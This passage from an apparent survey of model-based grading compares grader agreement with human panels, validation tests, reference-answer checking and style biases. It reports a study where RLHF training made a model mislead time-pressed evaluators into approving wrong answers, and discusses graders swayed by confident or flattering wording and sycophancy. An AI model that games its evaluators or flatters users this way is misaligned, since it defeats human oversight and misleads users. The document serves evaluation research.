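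Chance seems to explain less than half of the gap between the 85% raw agreement and the kappa of 0.48. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If both covered the same comparisons, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / 0.67, or 0.78, using the paper's figure of one third for chance agreement. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65% with ties included, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties counted. So about 20 points of the gap seem to come from ties and about 17 from chance. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the correction for chance accounts for nearly all of the gap. With chance agreement at 50%, raw agreement of 95.6% should give a kappa of 0.91, and the reported kappa is 0.90.

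The warning about 85% still stands, but readers of that figure should first check how ties were handled. Ties matter for revised answers because a revision often leaves an answer about as good as it was. A grader that always picks a winner would look fine on a test that drops ties, but would then rate revisions as improvements when people see none.

The ranking of the graders depended on the question set. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The paper's table of ranks shows this difference of 15 places, although its abstract gives the largest move as 14. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were near the top on all three question sets. Some of the changes in rank mean little, because all 21 kappas on MT-Bench lie between 0.376 and 0.511, so tiny differences can move a grader several places. The kappas on JudgeBench vary more widely, from 0.271 to 0.875.

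GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, released almost two years apart, match people's preferences about equally well, scoring 0.451 and 0.457. But on JudgeBench, which tests whether a grader picks the correct answer, GPT-5.4 scores 0.606 and GPT-4o only 0.309. A company that chose its grader by agreement with people's preferences could have picked Llama over GPT-5.4 and ended up with a grader that could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a grader on at least two sets, one about preference and one about correctness, which seems the minimum for grading revised answers.

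### Repeatability and validity

*Repeatability* is how often a grader gives the same verdict when it judges the same answer again. *Validity* is whether the verdict measures what the organiser wants to know. Norman and colleagues ran 17 of the graders three to five times on every pair and swapped the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992 between runs. It also had the strongest preference for one position, which it gave about 69% of the wins, compared with 50% for an even-handed grader. Swapping the answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 4% and 2%.

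A grader can be highly repeatable and still judge answers poorly. One that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless. High repeatability is also easy to get at temperature 0, which these graders used. A company that reports only that its grader gives the same score every time has therefore provided very little evidence that the grader judges well.

Answer length had almost no effect on the verdicts in this experiment. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 graders. Norman and colleagues used one prompt and one way of measuring the effect, and they caution against concluding that graders no longer favour long answers. They also switched off or limited the reasoning that most of the newer models normally do before answering, and the results might differ if those models reasoned as usual.

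### Why human agreement is the yardstick

When judges are expressing a preference and there is no answer key, nobody could agree with everyone, so a grader's agreement with the panel is best compared with how well panel members agree with one another. On MT-Bench, two people agreed 63% of the time with ties counted, which gives a kappa of about 0.45. A kappa of 0.48 therefore is close to the human figure, although it looks poor on its own. Of the 21 graders, some score above the human figure and some below.

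Agreement between humans varies widely with the task. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, examined 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on HealthBench, a test of AI answers to health questions. In each judgment, a physician decided whether an answer met one criterion, such as asking for missing information. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer and one criterion, most of them judged by two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since they passed answers 77% of the time, two of them would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance, so their actual agreement gives a kappa of a little under 0.4.

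A few unusually harsh physicians explain very little of the disagreement. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, compared with 15.8% for differences between criteria. Removing the votes of the seven physicians who stood out most lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

Borgohain and Mariathas describe the remaining 81.8% as specific to the case, but their statistical model has no separate term for the case. The remainder therefore includes real differences in quality between answers, which a good panel should detect, as well as disagreement and noise. A rough calculation from the rate of disagreement suggests that about 70% of the remainder comes from physicians disagreeing about the same case.

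Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about those in between. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation left out relevant facts or had ambiguous wording. Questions with no settled medical answer produced no more disagreement than straightforward ones. An organiser can therefore reduce disagreement a little by giving the panel more context, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and replacing the strict panellists would have almost no effect.

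A grader can disagree with a panel and still be right, because the whole panel can be wrong. If every panel member skims the shortened database command and accepts it, the panel agrees perfectly, and a grader that rejects the command for its missing `WHERE` clause gets a lower agreement score. Zheng and colleagues found signs that some disagreements were not due to grader error. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed that person GPT-4's judgment. People found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some may simply have deferred to a well-written explanation, so these figures don't show that GPT-4 was right.

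When people hardly agree, the standard also becomes too easy to meet, because if the panel's members are nearly guessing, a grader can match them by nearly guessing too.

### A close match and a poor one

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Eudaimonia*, tested whether chatbots flatter users, pretend to have human feelings or encourage emotional dependence. Claude Opus 4.6 graded whether each reply broke a given rule. To check the grader, six people working in pairs judged 90 of the replies. The grader agreed with them 86.7% of the time (κ 0.71), and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (κ 0.76). With only 90 replies, that 2.2-point gap could easily be due to chance, so on this evidence the grader agreed with people about as well as another person would.

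A second check was less flattering. Huang and colleagues drew 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules, and this time people agreed with each other on 86.7% and the grader agreed with them on 82.2%. The results for four of the rules show what the averages hide:

| Rule the reply might break | Two people agree | Grader agrees with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a personal life | 95% | 97.5% |
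| Expressing emotions | 85% | 92.5% |
| Deferring to a user who is wrong | 80% | 70% |
| Flattering the user | 90% | 70% |

Twenty replies per rule is a small sample, and the 90% for flattery means that two people agreed on 18 of them. But two other graders also did badly on flattery, agreeing with people only 65% of the time. An invented childhood is easy to identify in a reply, whereas judging whether praise is excessive requires a sense of how much the user deserved. A company that checked its grader only on the pooled figure would have missed this weakness, which matters for revised answers because revision can easily make an answer more flattering.

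The match was also specific to one grader. Given the same rules and the same 180 replies, GPT-5.4 agreed with people on only 71.7% of them (κ 0.44).

Raina and colleagues report much weaker agreement between graders and people. GPT-5.4 assessed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students and three model graders (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then rated how thorough each step of its reasoning was compared with the court's. The graders agreed moderately with one another, with an alpha of 0.41, but their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, from 0.16 for Claude to 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the graders are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

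The students' own alpha on thoroughness was only 0.09, which weakens that conclusion. Their scores bunched at 4 and 5, and most differences were a single point. By a standard formula from test theory, even a grader with perfect judgment would correlate at only about 0.5 with the average of three sets of scores this noisy. The graders may share a mistaken idea of good legal reasoning, or they may just be more consistent than the students, and these data don't show which. Students and graders ranked the three tested prompts in the same order, so the graders could have answered the broader question of which prompt worked best.

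### The z-score test

Several groups have tried to turn the vague standard "about as good as a person" into a test that a grader can pass or fail. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 54 models on 1,994 answers to questions about documents. Three trained annotators had compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The annotators agreed closely, with an average kappa of 0.801.

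A grader first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 of the 54 did. Correlation doesn't register constant harshness or leniency, so the second step used kappa:

z = (grader's average κ with the people − people's average κ with one another) / spread of the people's κ values

The spread is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the values typically lie from their average. Han and colleagues call a grader "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. They found 23 human-like graders and four super-consistent ones.

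Three annotators form only three pairs, so the spread in the formula is calculated from just three kappas. If those are 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, the spread is 0.016, and a grader at 0.77 fails with a z of −1.8. If they are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the average is the same but the spread is 0.082, so a grader at 0.73 passes with a z of −0.9, despite its lower kappa, because the panel's kappas vary more. The published scores also don't quite fit the published human average of 0.801. A grader with a kappa of 0.780 received a z of −0.04, which implies a human average of about 0.78.

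A good z-score means that the grader agreed with these three annotators, on this kind of question, about as well as they agreed with one another. "Super-consistent" graders agreed with the annotators slightly more than the annotators agreed among themselves. As with GPT-4 on MT-Bench, this can happen when a grader tends to side with the majority, so it doesn't prove that the grader has better judgment.

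### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test that accounts for chance. It needs at least three people and, in most cases, 50 to 100 answers. The organiser sets one person aside and counts how often the grader matches the remaining people at least as well as that person does, and how often that person matches them at least as well as the grader does. The organiser then repeats this for each of the other people.

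Because people cost more, the grader is allowed to do somewhat worse than they do, by a margin called ε (epsilon). Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 if the grader would replace crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. For each person, a significance test checks whether the grader's shortfall is smaller than ε. The grader passes if this holds for at least half of the people, after a correction for running several tests.

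For example, suppose one person is set aside, and that person and the grader are each compared with the others on 100 answers. They match the others equally well on 80 answers, the person does better on 12, and the grader does better on 8. The grader is therefore at least as good on 88 and the person on 92, which gives the grader a shortfall of 0.04. With an ε of 0.1, the result isn't statistically significant (p is about 0.09), so the grader doesn't beat this person. With an ε of 0.2, the grader beats this person easily. The conclusion can therefore depend on how expensive the person was, since the suggested ε is largest for graders that would replace experts. That makes economic sense, but a company checking medical answers may want a smaller ε.

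Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. Results varied widely, even within one task. When the models rated pictures of skin lesions, all of them passed on colour and struggled with shape. None passed on MT-Bench, including GPT-4o, although GPT-4 had become known for matching human agreement on that question set. Failing doesn't prove that a grader is worse than people, because when the remaining people are few and divided, the test can rarely establish whether the model or the excluded person represents them better. The MT-Bench sample had only about two annotators per item, and they agreed with each other 66% of the time.

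The test also requires the same people to judge all the answers, which is impractical for large panels. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human verdicts for each answer, replaces one at random with the grader's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap. It repeats this hundreds of times with different random draws. The grader passes if the results show, with 95% confidence, that the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%.

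Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as graders, some as recent as GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 47%. Results varied greatly by dataset, with every grader passing on one set of restaurant reviews and none passing on a set about persuasion. About 100 answers were usually enough for the test.

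One dataset consists of pictures whose correct labels are known, so the test's results could be checked against them. On this dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as an average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works, though it comes from a task where people are right 94% of the time.

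At the other extreme, a simulated grader that answered at random began to pass the test once the people's alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2. By that rule, the law students' ratings of thoroughness, with an alpha of 0.09, were too inconsistent to use in testing whether a grader could replace the students.

If a grader passes either version of the test, a user can conclude that it represents the panel's shared opinion about as well as a typical member does, within the chosen allowance, for this task and this pool of people. Passing doesn't show that the grader can replace the whole panel, because both versions compare it with one person at a time. A panel's pooled verdict is usually better than any single member's, since individual errors cancel out.

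## Checking whether an answer is accurate

Whether a judge can tell a right answer from a wrong one depends largely on what the judge can check it against. A reference answer makes this easiest, but someone has to write one for every question. Documents, such as a company's policies, can serve many questions, but the judge has to find and interpret the right passage. Without either, the judge can split the answer into single claims and search for evidence on each, which requires a search tool and much more time.

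### Comparing with a reference answer

When the correct answer is a short fact, checking a response against it takes little judgment. For *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a human annotator labelled 50 answers from each model for each type of question. The annotator agreed with the grader on 98.0% of answers to questions with one correct answer and 99.3% of answers to questions with several. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a test on the EU's AI Act, a human reviewer agreed with the grader in all 50 sampled cases, but with a sample this small, the true disagreement rate could still be almost 6%.

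Longer answers are harder to check because they can be partly right. An annotator for *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) labelled 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect, and models then labelled the same answers with access to the reference answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the annotator's label 69% of the time. Merging "correct" and "incomplete" raised this to 84%, so about half of the disagreements were over whether an answer was complete. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, matched 54% of the labels when its prompt repeated the question and 50% when it didn't.

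Graders can miss errors even when they have a reference. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) used several reference translations to audit machine translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. On 300 items that the author had also labelled, three graders caught between 33% and 64% of the errors. The grader that caught 33%, Kimi K2.6, agreed with the author's labels 77% of the time. The published rates imply that 73 of the 300 items contained an error, so a grader that accepted every translation would have agreed with the labels 76% of the time.

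Legal experts can differ widely when grading the same answers. In *LEXam* (2025), three experts scored 50 exam answers from 0 to 10, and their scores differed by almost two points on average. A jury of models passed the alternative annotator test, even without an allowance for its lower cost. When compared with each expert in turn, the jury was closer to the average of the other two on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers. Averaging gives the jury some advantage here because it keeps its scores away from the extremes. In contrast, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that a model's grades diverged substantially from those of human examiners on a qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber.

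Organisers can sometimes rewrite a question so that no judge is needed. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, many with formulas as answers. The same formula can be written in many equivalent ways, and a model grader would have made errors in recognising them. The researchers therefore gave a value for each quantity in the formula and asked for a number. Even then, they later found two problems with conventions so loosely specified that more than one number was acceptable.

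### Checking against supplied documents

A judge who has documents to consult can check whether they support the answer. Researchers call this support *groundedness*. An answer can be grounded and still be wrong if the documents are out of date, or if the judge has only some of them.

Checking an answer can require more than one document. One Korean fire-safety decree defines a "windowless floor" by comparing the area of its openings with its floor area, but a different decree gives the rule for measuring floor area. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each required two linked documents, then withheld the second one. The correct choice was then that the question couldn't be answered. GPT-4o chose it 72% of the time, and four other models chose it 43% to 54% of the time. These models were answering questions, not grading, but a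 grader that checks an answer against incomplete documents can make the same mistake and guess at what is missing.

Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, measured groundedness and correctness separately. Their chatbot answers students' questions about postponing exams. A search program picks six passages from the policy documents, and a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, writes an answer from them. Three people scored each quality from 0 to 2 for the answers to 43 questions. They agreed closely on groundedness (Krippendorff's alpha 0.89) and less closely on correctness (0.69).

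GPT-5.4 scored the same answers after reading the retrieved passages and three worked examples. Its average score for groundedness was almost the same as people's, 1.67 against 1.63. For correctness, it averaged 1.44 and people averaged 1.24, and its kappa with them was only 0.14. The passages may explain part of this disagreement, because for about one answerable question in nine, the search program retrieved none that contained the answer. A grader working from the same passages would have had trouble noticing what the chatbot had missed.

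### Splitting an answer into claims

Suppose the user with the old database accounts receives this answer:

```
Run DELETE FROM users WHERE status = 'inactive', which
deletes every account marked inactive. It works in MySQL
and PostgreSQL, and IBM researchers developed SQL in the
1970s. If you change your mind tomorrow, run ROLLBACK and
the accounts will come back.
```

The judge first splits the three sentences into single claims, because a sentence can be partly true. It then rewrites each claim to make sense alone, so "It works in MySQL" becomes "The command `DELETE FROM users WHERE status = 'inactive'` works in MySQL". Next, it drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, the judge searches for evidence, reads the results, searches again if they are inconclusive, and gives a verdict.

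| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The command deletes every account marked inactive | Supported |
| The command works in MySQL | Supported |
| The command works in PostgreSQL | Supported |
| IBM researchers developed SQL in the 1970s | True but irrelevant, so not counted |
| ROLLBACK will restore the accounts tomorrow | Not supported |

The last claim is wrong because `ROLLBACK` cancels only changes that the database has not yet made permanent. By default, both databases make a deletion permanent as soon as the command finishes.

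*Precision* is the share of counted claims that the evidence supports. An answer could reach 100% by making one safe claim and stopping, so organisers also measure completeness, often called *recall*. One way is to choose a number K of supported claims that a reader would want and see how close the answer comes to it. With K set at 5:

precision = 3 / 4 = 0.75

recall = 3 / 5 = 0.60

combined score (F1) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

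This kind of recall counts any relevant true claim, even one the user didn't need. A stricter version starts from a list of points a good answer should contain. If the list were the filtered command, advice to make a backup first, and a way to preview which accounts will be removed, this answer would cover one of three.

Precision also gives every error the same weight. A wrong statement about PostgreSQL would lower it as much as the false promise about `ROLLBACK`, which could lead the user to lose the accounts. A claim-by-claim check can also miss an error that the answer never states. If a revision says that `DELETE FROM users` "removes the old accounts", that claim is true, but the command also deletes every other account, which the sentence doesn't mention. The judge needs to check what the command does as well as whether the sentence about it is true.

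### SAFE and its successors

The best-known test of this method is *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), by Wei, Yang and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind. Their grader, SAFE, followed the steps above with GPT-3.5 as the model and Google Search as the source. They ran it on about 16,000 claims from 496 model-written biographies. An earlier project had paid people to label each claim.

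SAFE gave the same label as the human raters on 72% of the claims. The researchers then used the open web to determine the right label for 100 randomly chosen disagreements. SAFE was right in 76 of them and the human raters in 19. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the human raters.

The result is good evidence that a cheap grader with a search engine can beat hired annotators at this job, but the comparison was uneven. The annotators had checked claims against Wikipedia, while both SAFE and the researchers who decided the disagreements had the whole web. Some of the 76 cases may therefore have been true statements that Wikipedia didn't contain. The 100 cases also exclude claims on which SAFE and the annotators agreed but were both wrong. The annotators weren't specialists, so the comparison doesn't show how SAFE would do against a historian checking a biography in their own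 field.

OpenAI used a similar method in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety and testing document. For public question sets, OpenAI's o3 model listed the relevant claims in an answer, and another copy of o3 looked them up in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. For prompts resembling real ChatGPT traffic, a grader with web access also separated major errors from minor ones. OpenAI could then report the share of answers with at least one major error, which avoids counting every error equally.

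To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently assess the claims it had extracted. They agreed with it 75% of the time. When staff examined the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had. This matches the SAFE result, although in both cases the grader's developers decided who was right. Because the people only checked claims that the grader had extracted, the comparison could not reveal errors in any claims it had missed.

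Using search to check answers can also introduce errors. Korea reorganised its fire-safety code in 2022, and Chae and colleagues report that search engines often still rank the old pages first because so many people have clicked on them. A grader that relies on the top result would then reject a revised answer that correctly follows the new code.

### Grading without a trusted reference

Many graders have no reference answer, documents or search tool, so they must judge an answer using only the question and what the model learned in training. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people judged each of the 1,200 answers, counting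 it as incorrect if it contained any mistake. Five of the models then graded the answers too.

Without a correct reference, the graders agreed well with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference in pairwise comparisons, its agreement with the experts (kappa) fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on the questions it had got wrong.

To judge an answer without outside help, a grader has to work out the right answer, or at least recognise it. If it mistakenly assumes that `ROLLBACK` restores deleted accounts a day later, it will accept an answer with the same error and may reject one that correctly warns the deletion is permanent. Telling it to check carefully won't help much, because the check relies on the same false assumption.

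Krumdick and colleagues also varied the reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly:

| Reference given to the graders | κ with the experts |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified as correct | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited by a person to be wrong | 0.21 |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of 0.06 to 0.08, so the difference between an irrelevant reference and none is probably noise. The bottom row shows a real effect. A wrong reference did much more harm than a missing one, because the graders tended to follow it even on questions that GPT-4o could answer.

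The verified references suggest that a test is cheaper to prepare when a model drafts each reference and a specialist checks it. A good reference can also matter more than a good grader. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could outperform GPT-4o at grading the same answers when Qwen had the human-written references and GPT-4o did not.

These graders date from 2024, and newer models can answer many more questions. That would explain why Claude Opus 4.6 did so much better than GPT-4o when Norman and colleagues tested both on JudgeBench. But revised answers often concern matters no model could have learned in training, such as a company's current refund policy or last week's change to a product. The newest grader is in the same position on those matters as GPT-4o was on the finance questions.

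### Strict graders and lenient graders

A grader can err by rejecting good answers or by accepting bad ones, and published checks have found strong tendencies in both directions.

Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o grade its own answers to real questions about Korean fire-safety law, using the fire agency's official replies as references. Two of the researchers also graded the answers. GPT-4o was strict even though it was grading its own work, wrongly rejecting 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly accepting 0.9%. It accepted 85% of the good answers and rejected 97% of the bad ones.

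*LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the AICET group at the National University of Singapore, reports the opposite. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and then all 14 judged the feedback. The graders accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. The campus chatbot's grader was also lenient, but less so.

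The reference answer is one likely cause. In the fire-safety study, GPT-4o's prompt allowed a pass only if an answer was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", so a single verdict covered both accuracy and completeness. Many official replies were short, and the grader tended to reject answers that gave more detail than the official reply. The human raters could confirm that the extra detail was right because they had the relevant legal documents, which the grader's prompt did not include. Feedback on a faulty program, by contrast, can be valid in many ways. The grader must assess on its own whether the feedback is sound, and plausible feedback on a real bug is easy to accept.

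But a grader can still be lenient when it has a reference, as Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) found in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*. They tested how well a model recalled details from old conversations, and GPT-6.1 Terra graded its answers against references. Two people checked a random sample and agreed with the grader on 92 of 99 answers (κ 0.81). In six of the seven disagreements, the people were stricter.

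Five disagreements in the full set of checked answers came from a single question. The model's response stated that nothing relevant was found, then gave general advice that happened to include the reference answer. The grader accepted this because it contained the right words, but the people rejected it because it showed no sign that the model had remembered anything. So a grader is lenient when the rule is that an answer must contain the reference, and strict when the answer must be as comprehensive as the reference.

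The choice of grading model also matters. In the same project, Qwen3-14B originally graded its own answers. When GPT-6.1 Terra regraded them under the same rules, 94 verdicts changed, 84 of them from incorrect to correct.

These studies differ in language, subject, model and prompt, so the explanation above is plausible but untested. An organiser can't safely predict which way a new grader will lean, so they have to measure it on answers that people have judged.

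Whether a grader is too lenient or too strict affects how it judges revised answers. A lenient grader lets new errors through and understates the difference between two versions. Farinas and colleagues found such an understatement when they ran their chatbot's model in a less compressed form on another company's servers. People's correctness ratings rose from 1.24 to 1.43, while the grader's rose much less. The grader's kappa with people also rose, from 0.14 to 0.46, which the researchers take as a sign that agreement improves with answer quality. This would be expected of a lenient grader, since better answers contain fewer errors for it to miss. Revisions also often add correct detail, and a strict grader tied to a short reference may reject them for it.

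AICET partly corrected for the graders' leniency by treating feedback as invalid whenever at least four of the 14 graders marked it invalid. This cut the largest error in the estimated quality of a model's feedback from 17.6% to 2.8%, while a majority vote cut it only to 14.8%. The rule works because lenient graders rarely mark valid feedback as invalid. With graders like the one in the fire-safety study, which already reject good answers, it would reject even more of them.

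### Errors that people miss

Human judges are the standard in nearly all of these comparisons, but they also miss errors, especially when they are short of time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined the effect of training a model to win human approval. Participants had 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. After the training, the model was no better at the tasks, but people approved its answers more often. Their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming problems.

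The researchers also trained a model by rewarding it only for right answers or for programs that passed every test. It became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the text questions, its explanations were unconvincing and left many people unsure. Approval under time pressure therefore seems to depend heavily on how persuasive an answer is, and a revision can make an answer more persuasive without correcting its errors.

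More time and expertise help, but they don't remove the problem. Krumdick and colleagues' annotators had a written solution for every question and could use any source except a chatbot. All three gave the same clear verdict on only 54% of the answers. On 14%, they reached no consensus or agreed only that they weren't sure. The researchers left those answers out, so the kappas in their study describe the answers people found easier to judge.

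### Errors in the reference

A grader that perfectly follows a wrong reference answer will also be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 GPT-4-written reference answers they had taken from MT-Bench and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Those references are part of MT-Bench's standard grading procedure.

Reference answers written by experts are better, but they can still contain errors. When Chandra and colleagues first marked the physics answers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, several didn't match the solutions supplied by the physicists who had set the problems. The physicists rechecked their solutions and found subtle errors. After they corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases, which brought its score to 49 out of 50.

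As models become more accurate than the people who write the reference answers, a mismatch becomes weaker evidence that the model is wrong. When a strong model disagrees with a reference, it is worth having a specialist check both before counting the model's answer as wrong. This won't catch mistakes that the model and the reference share, so the specialist should also check a few answers that match.

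## How style and flattery sway people and models

Even judges with every means of checking an answer can misjudge it because it is long, neatly formatted, confidently worded or agreeable. A revision can change any of these qualities without changing the facts.

### Length and formatting

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve versions of its answers to 40 general questions. Some versions were correct, others contained planted factual errors or bad English, and each kind was written at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Crowd workers, 20 better-qualified annotators ("experts"), GPT-4 and Claude-1 compared the versions in pairs. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

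Crowd workers gave long answers with several major errors a rating of 1025, and short answers with no errors 970. The major errors included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Experts and GPT-4 rated the short correct answers well above the long ones with major errors, but GPT-4 preferred long answers with several *minor* errors to short correct ones. In its written explanations, it sometimes noted the errors and still chose the longer answer. The judging instructions mentioned level of detail, so the researchers had asked for some preference for length.

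*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that people's ratings rose with answer length until the answers became repetitive.

Newer model graders differ in how much they favour longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five of them 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but supposedly no better. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the grader chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off copy of the longer one. All five graders picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even those that favoured padding could recognise completeness.

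These scores are hard to reconcile with the near-zero length effect that Norman and colleagues measured in 21 graders. The difference may come from the pairs, since Soumik's were built to isolate padding, whereas answers in ordinary pairs differ in other ways as well as length. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human choices between long answers, falls between the two. It reports 419 cases in which GPT-4o's choice differed from the human one, and in 248 of them (59%) GPT-4o picked a longer answer over a concise one.

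Formatting had a larger effect than length on most of Soumik's graders. Given the same content in plain prose and in markdown (headings, bullets and bold text), four of the five graders strongly preferred markdown, with scores from 0.40 to 0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored 0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the same four graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

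A comparison based on two people and 30 pairs is weak evidence that model graders overrate formatting, and a larger study suggests that people like formatting too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature. They tested model graders and *reward models*, which learn from human choices to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs that differed in list formatting, compared with more than half of those that differed in jargon or vagueness. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer in a pair had a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time.

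### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They had models answer in a normal tone, a cautious and uncertain tone, or an authoritative and persuasive tone. They asked crowd workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and mark whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves.

| Tone of the answer | Crowd workers saw a factual error | Researchers saw a factual error |
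|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the answers that actually contained the most errors. The cautious answers were more accurate, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The table leaves out refusals, which the cautious tone made much more common. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own column isn't an unbiased standard, but a small bias would not easily explain why the two columns move in opposite directions.

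Conversely, people seem to become more sceptical when an AI hedges. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the AI statements that were wrong, and acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%. Hedging based on the AI's own uncertainty was less precise, with 69% of hedges falling on errors. Acceptance of correct statements that the AI wrongly hedged fell from 87% to 49%, a larger drop than for the errors, though the study's comparisons for self-hedging were not statistically significant.

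Model graders also penalise hedging. In *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 research papers, once in a confident style and once in a cautious one, with instructions not to change the science. Six model graders reviewed each version separately. All six gave the higher score to the confident version more often than to the cautious one, from 1.3 times as often for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7 times as often for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one.

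Most of the effect comes from graders penalizing hedging. The cautious papers contained about nine times as many hedges as the originals, and all six graders scored them lower. Only two graders scored the confident papers above the originals. Some of the penalty may be deserved, since a heavily hedged claim is arguably weaker, even though automated checks found the content largely unchanged. Lighter hedging also lowered scores in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), where seven open models scored job-interview answers 0.41 to 1.30 points lower when the candidate used phrases such as "I think".

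Agreement with people does not protect a grader from favoring confident wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for confidence, yet on the original papers it matched human reviewers better than the other five graders did, and slightly better than the reviewers matched one another. The risk for revised answers is that a rewrite changes "this probably works in your version" to "this works in your version". Crowd workers would then be less likely to notice an error, and a grader may raise the score.

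### Agreement with the user

Suppose a user writes, "I think `DELETE FROM users` only removes inactive accounts, right?" An answer that says yes is pleasant to read, but a user who trusts it and runs the command would delete every account in the table. Researchers call this tendency to agree with or flatter the user *sycophancy*.

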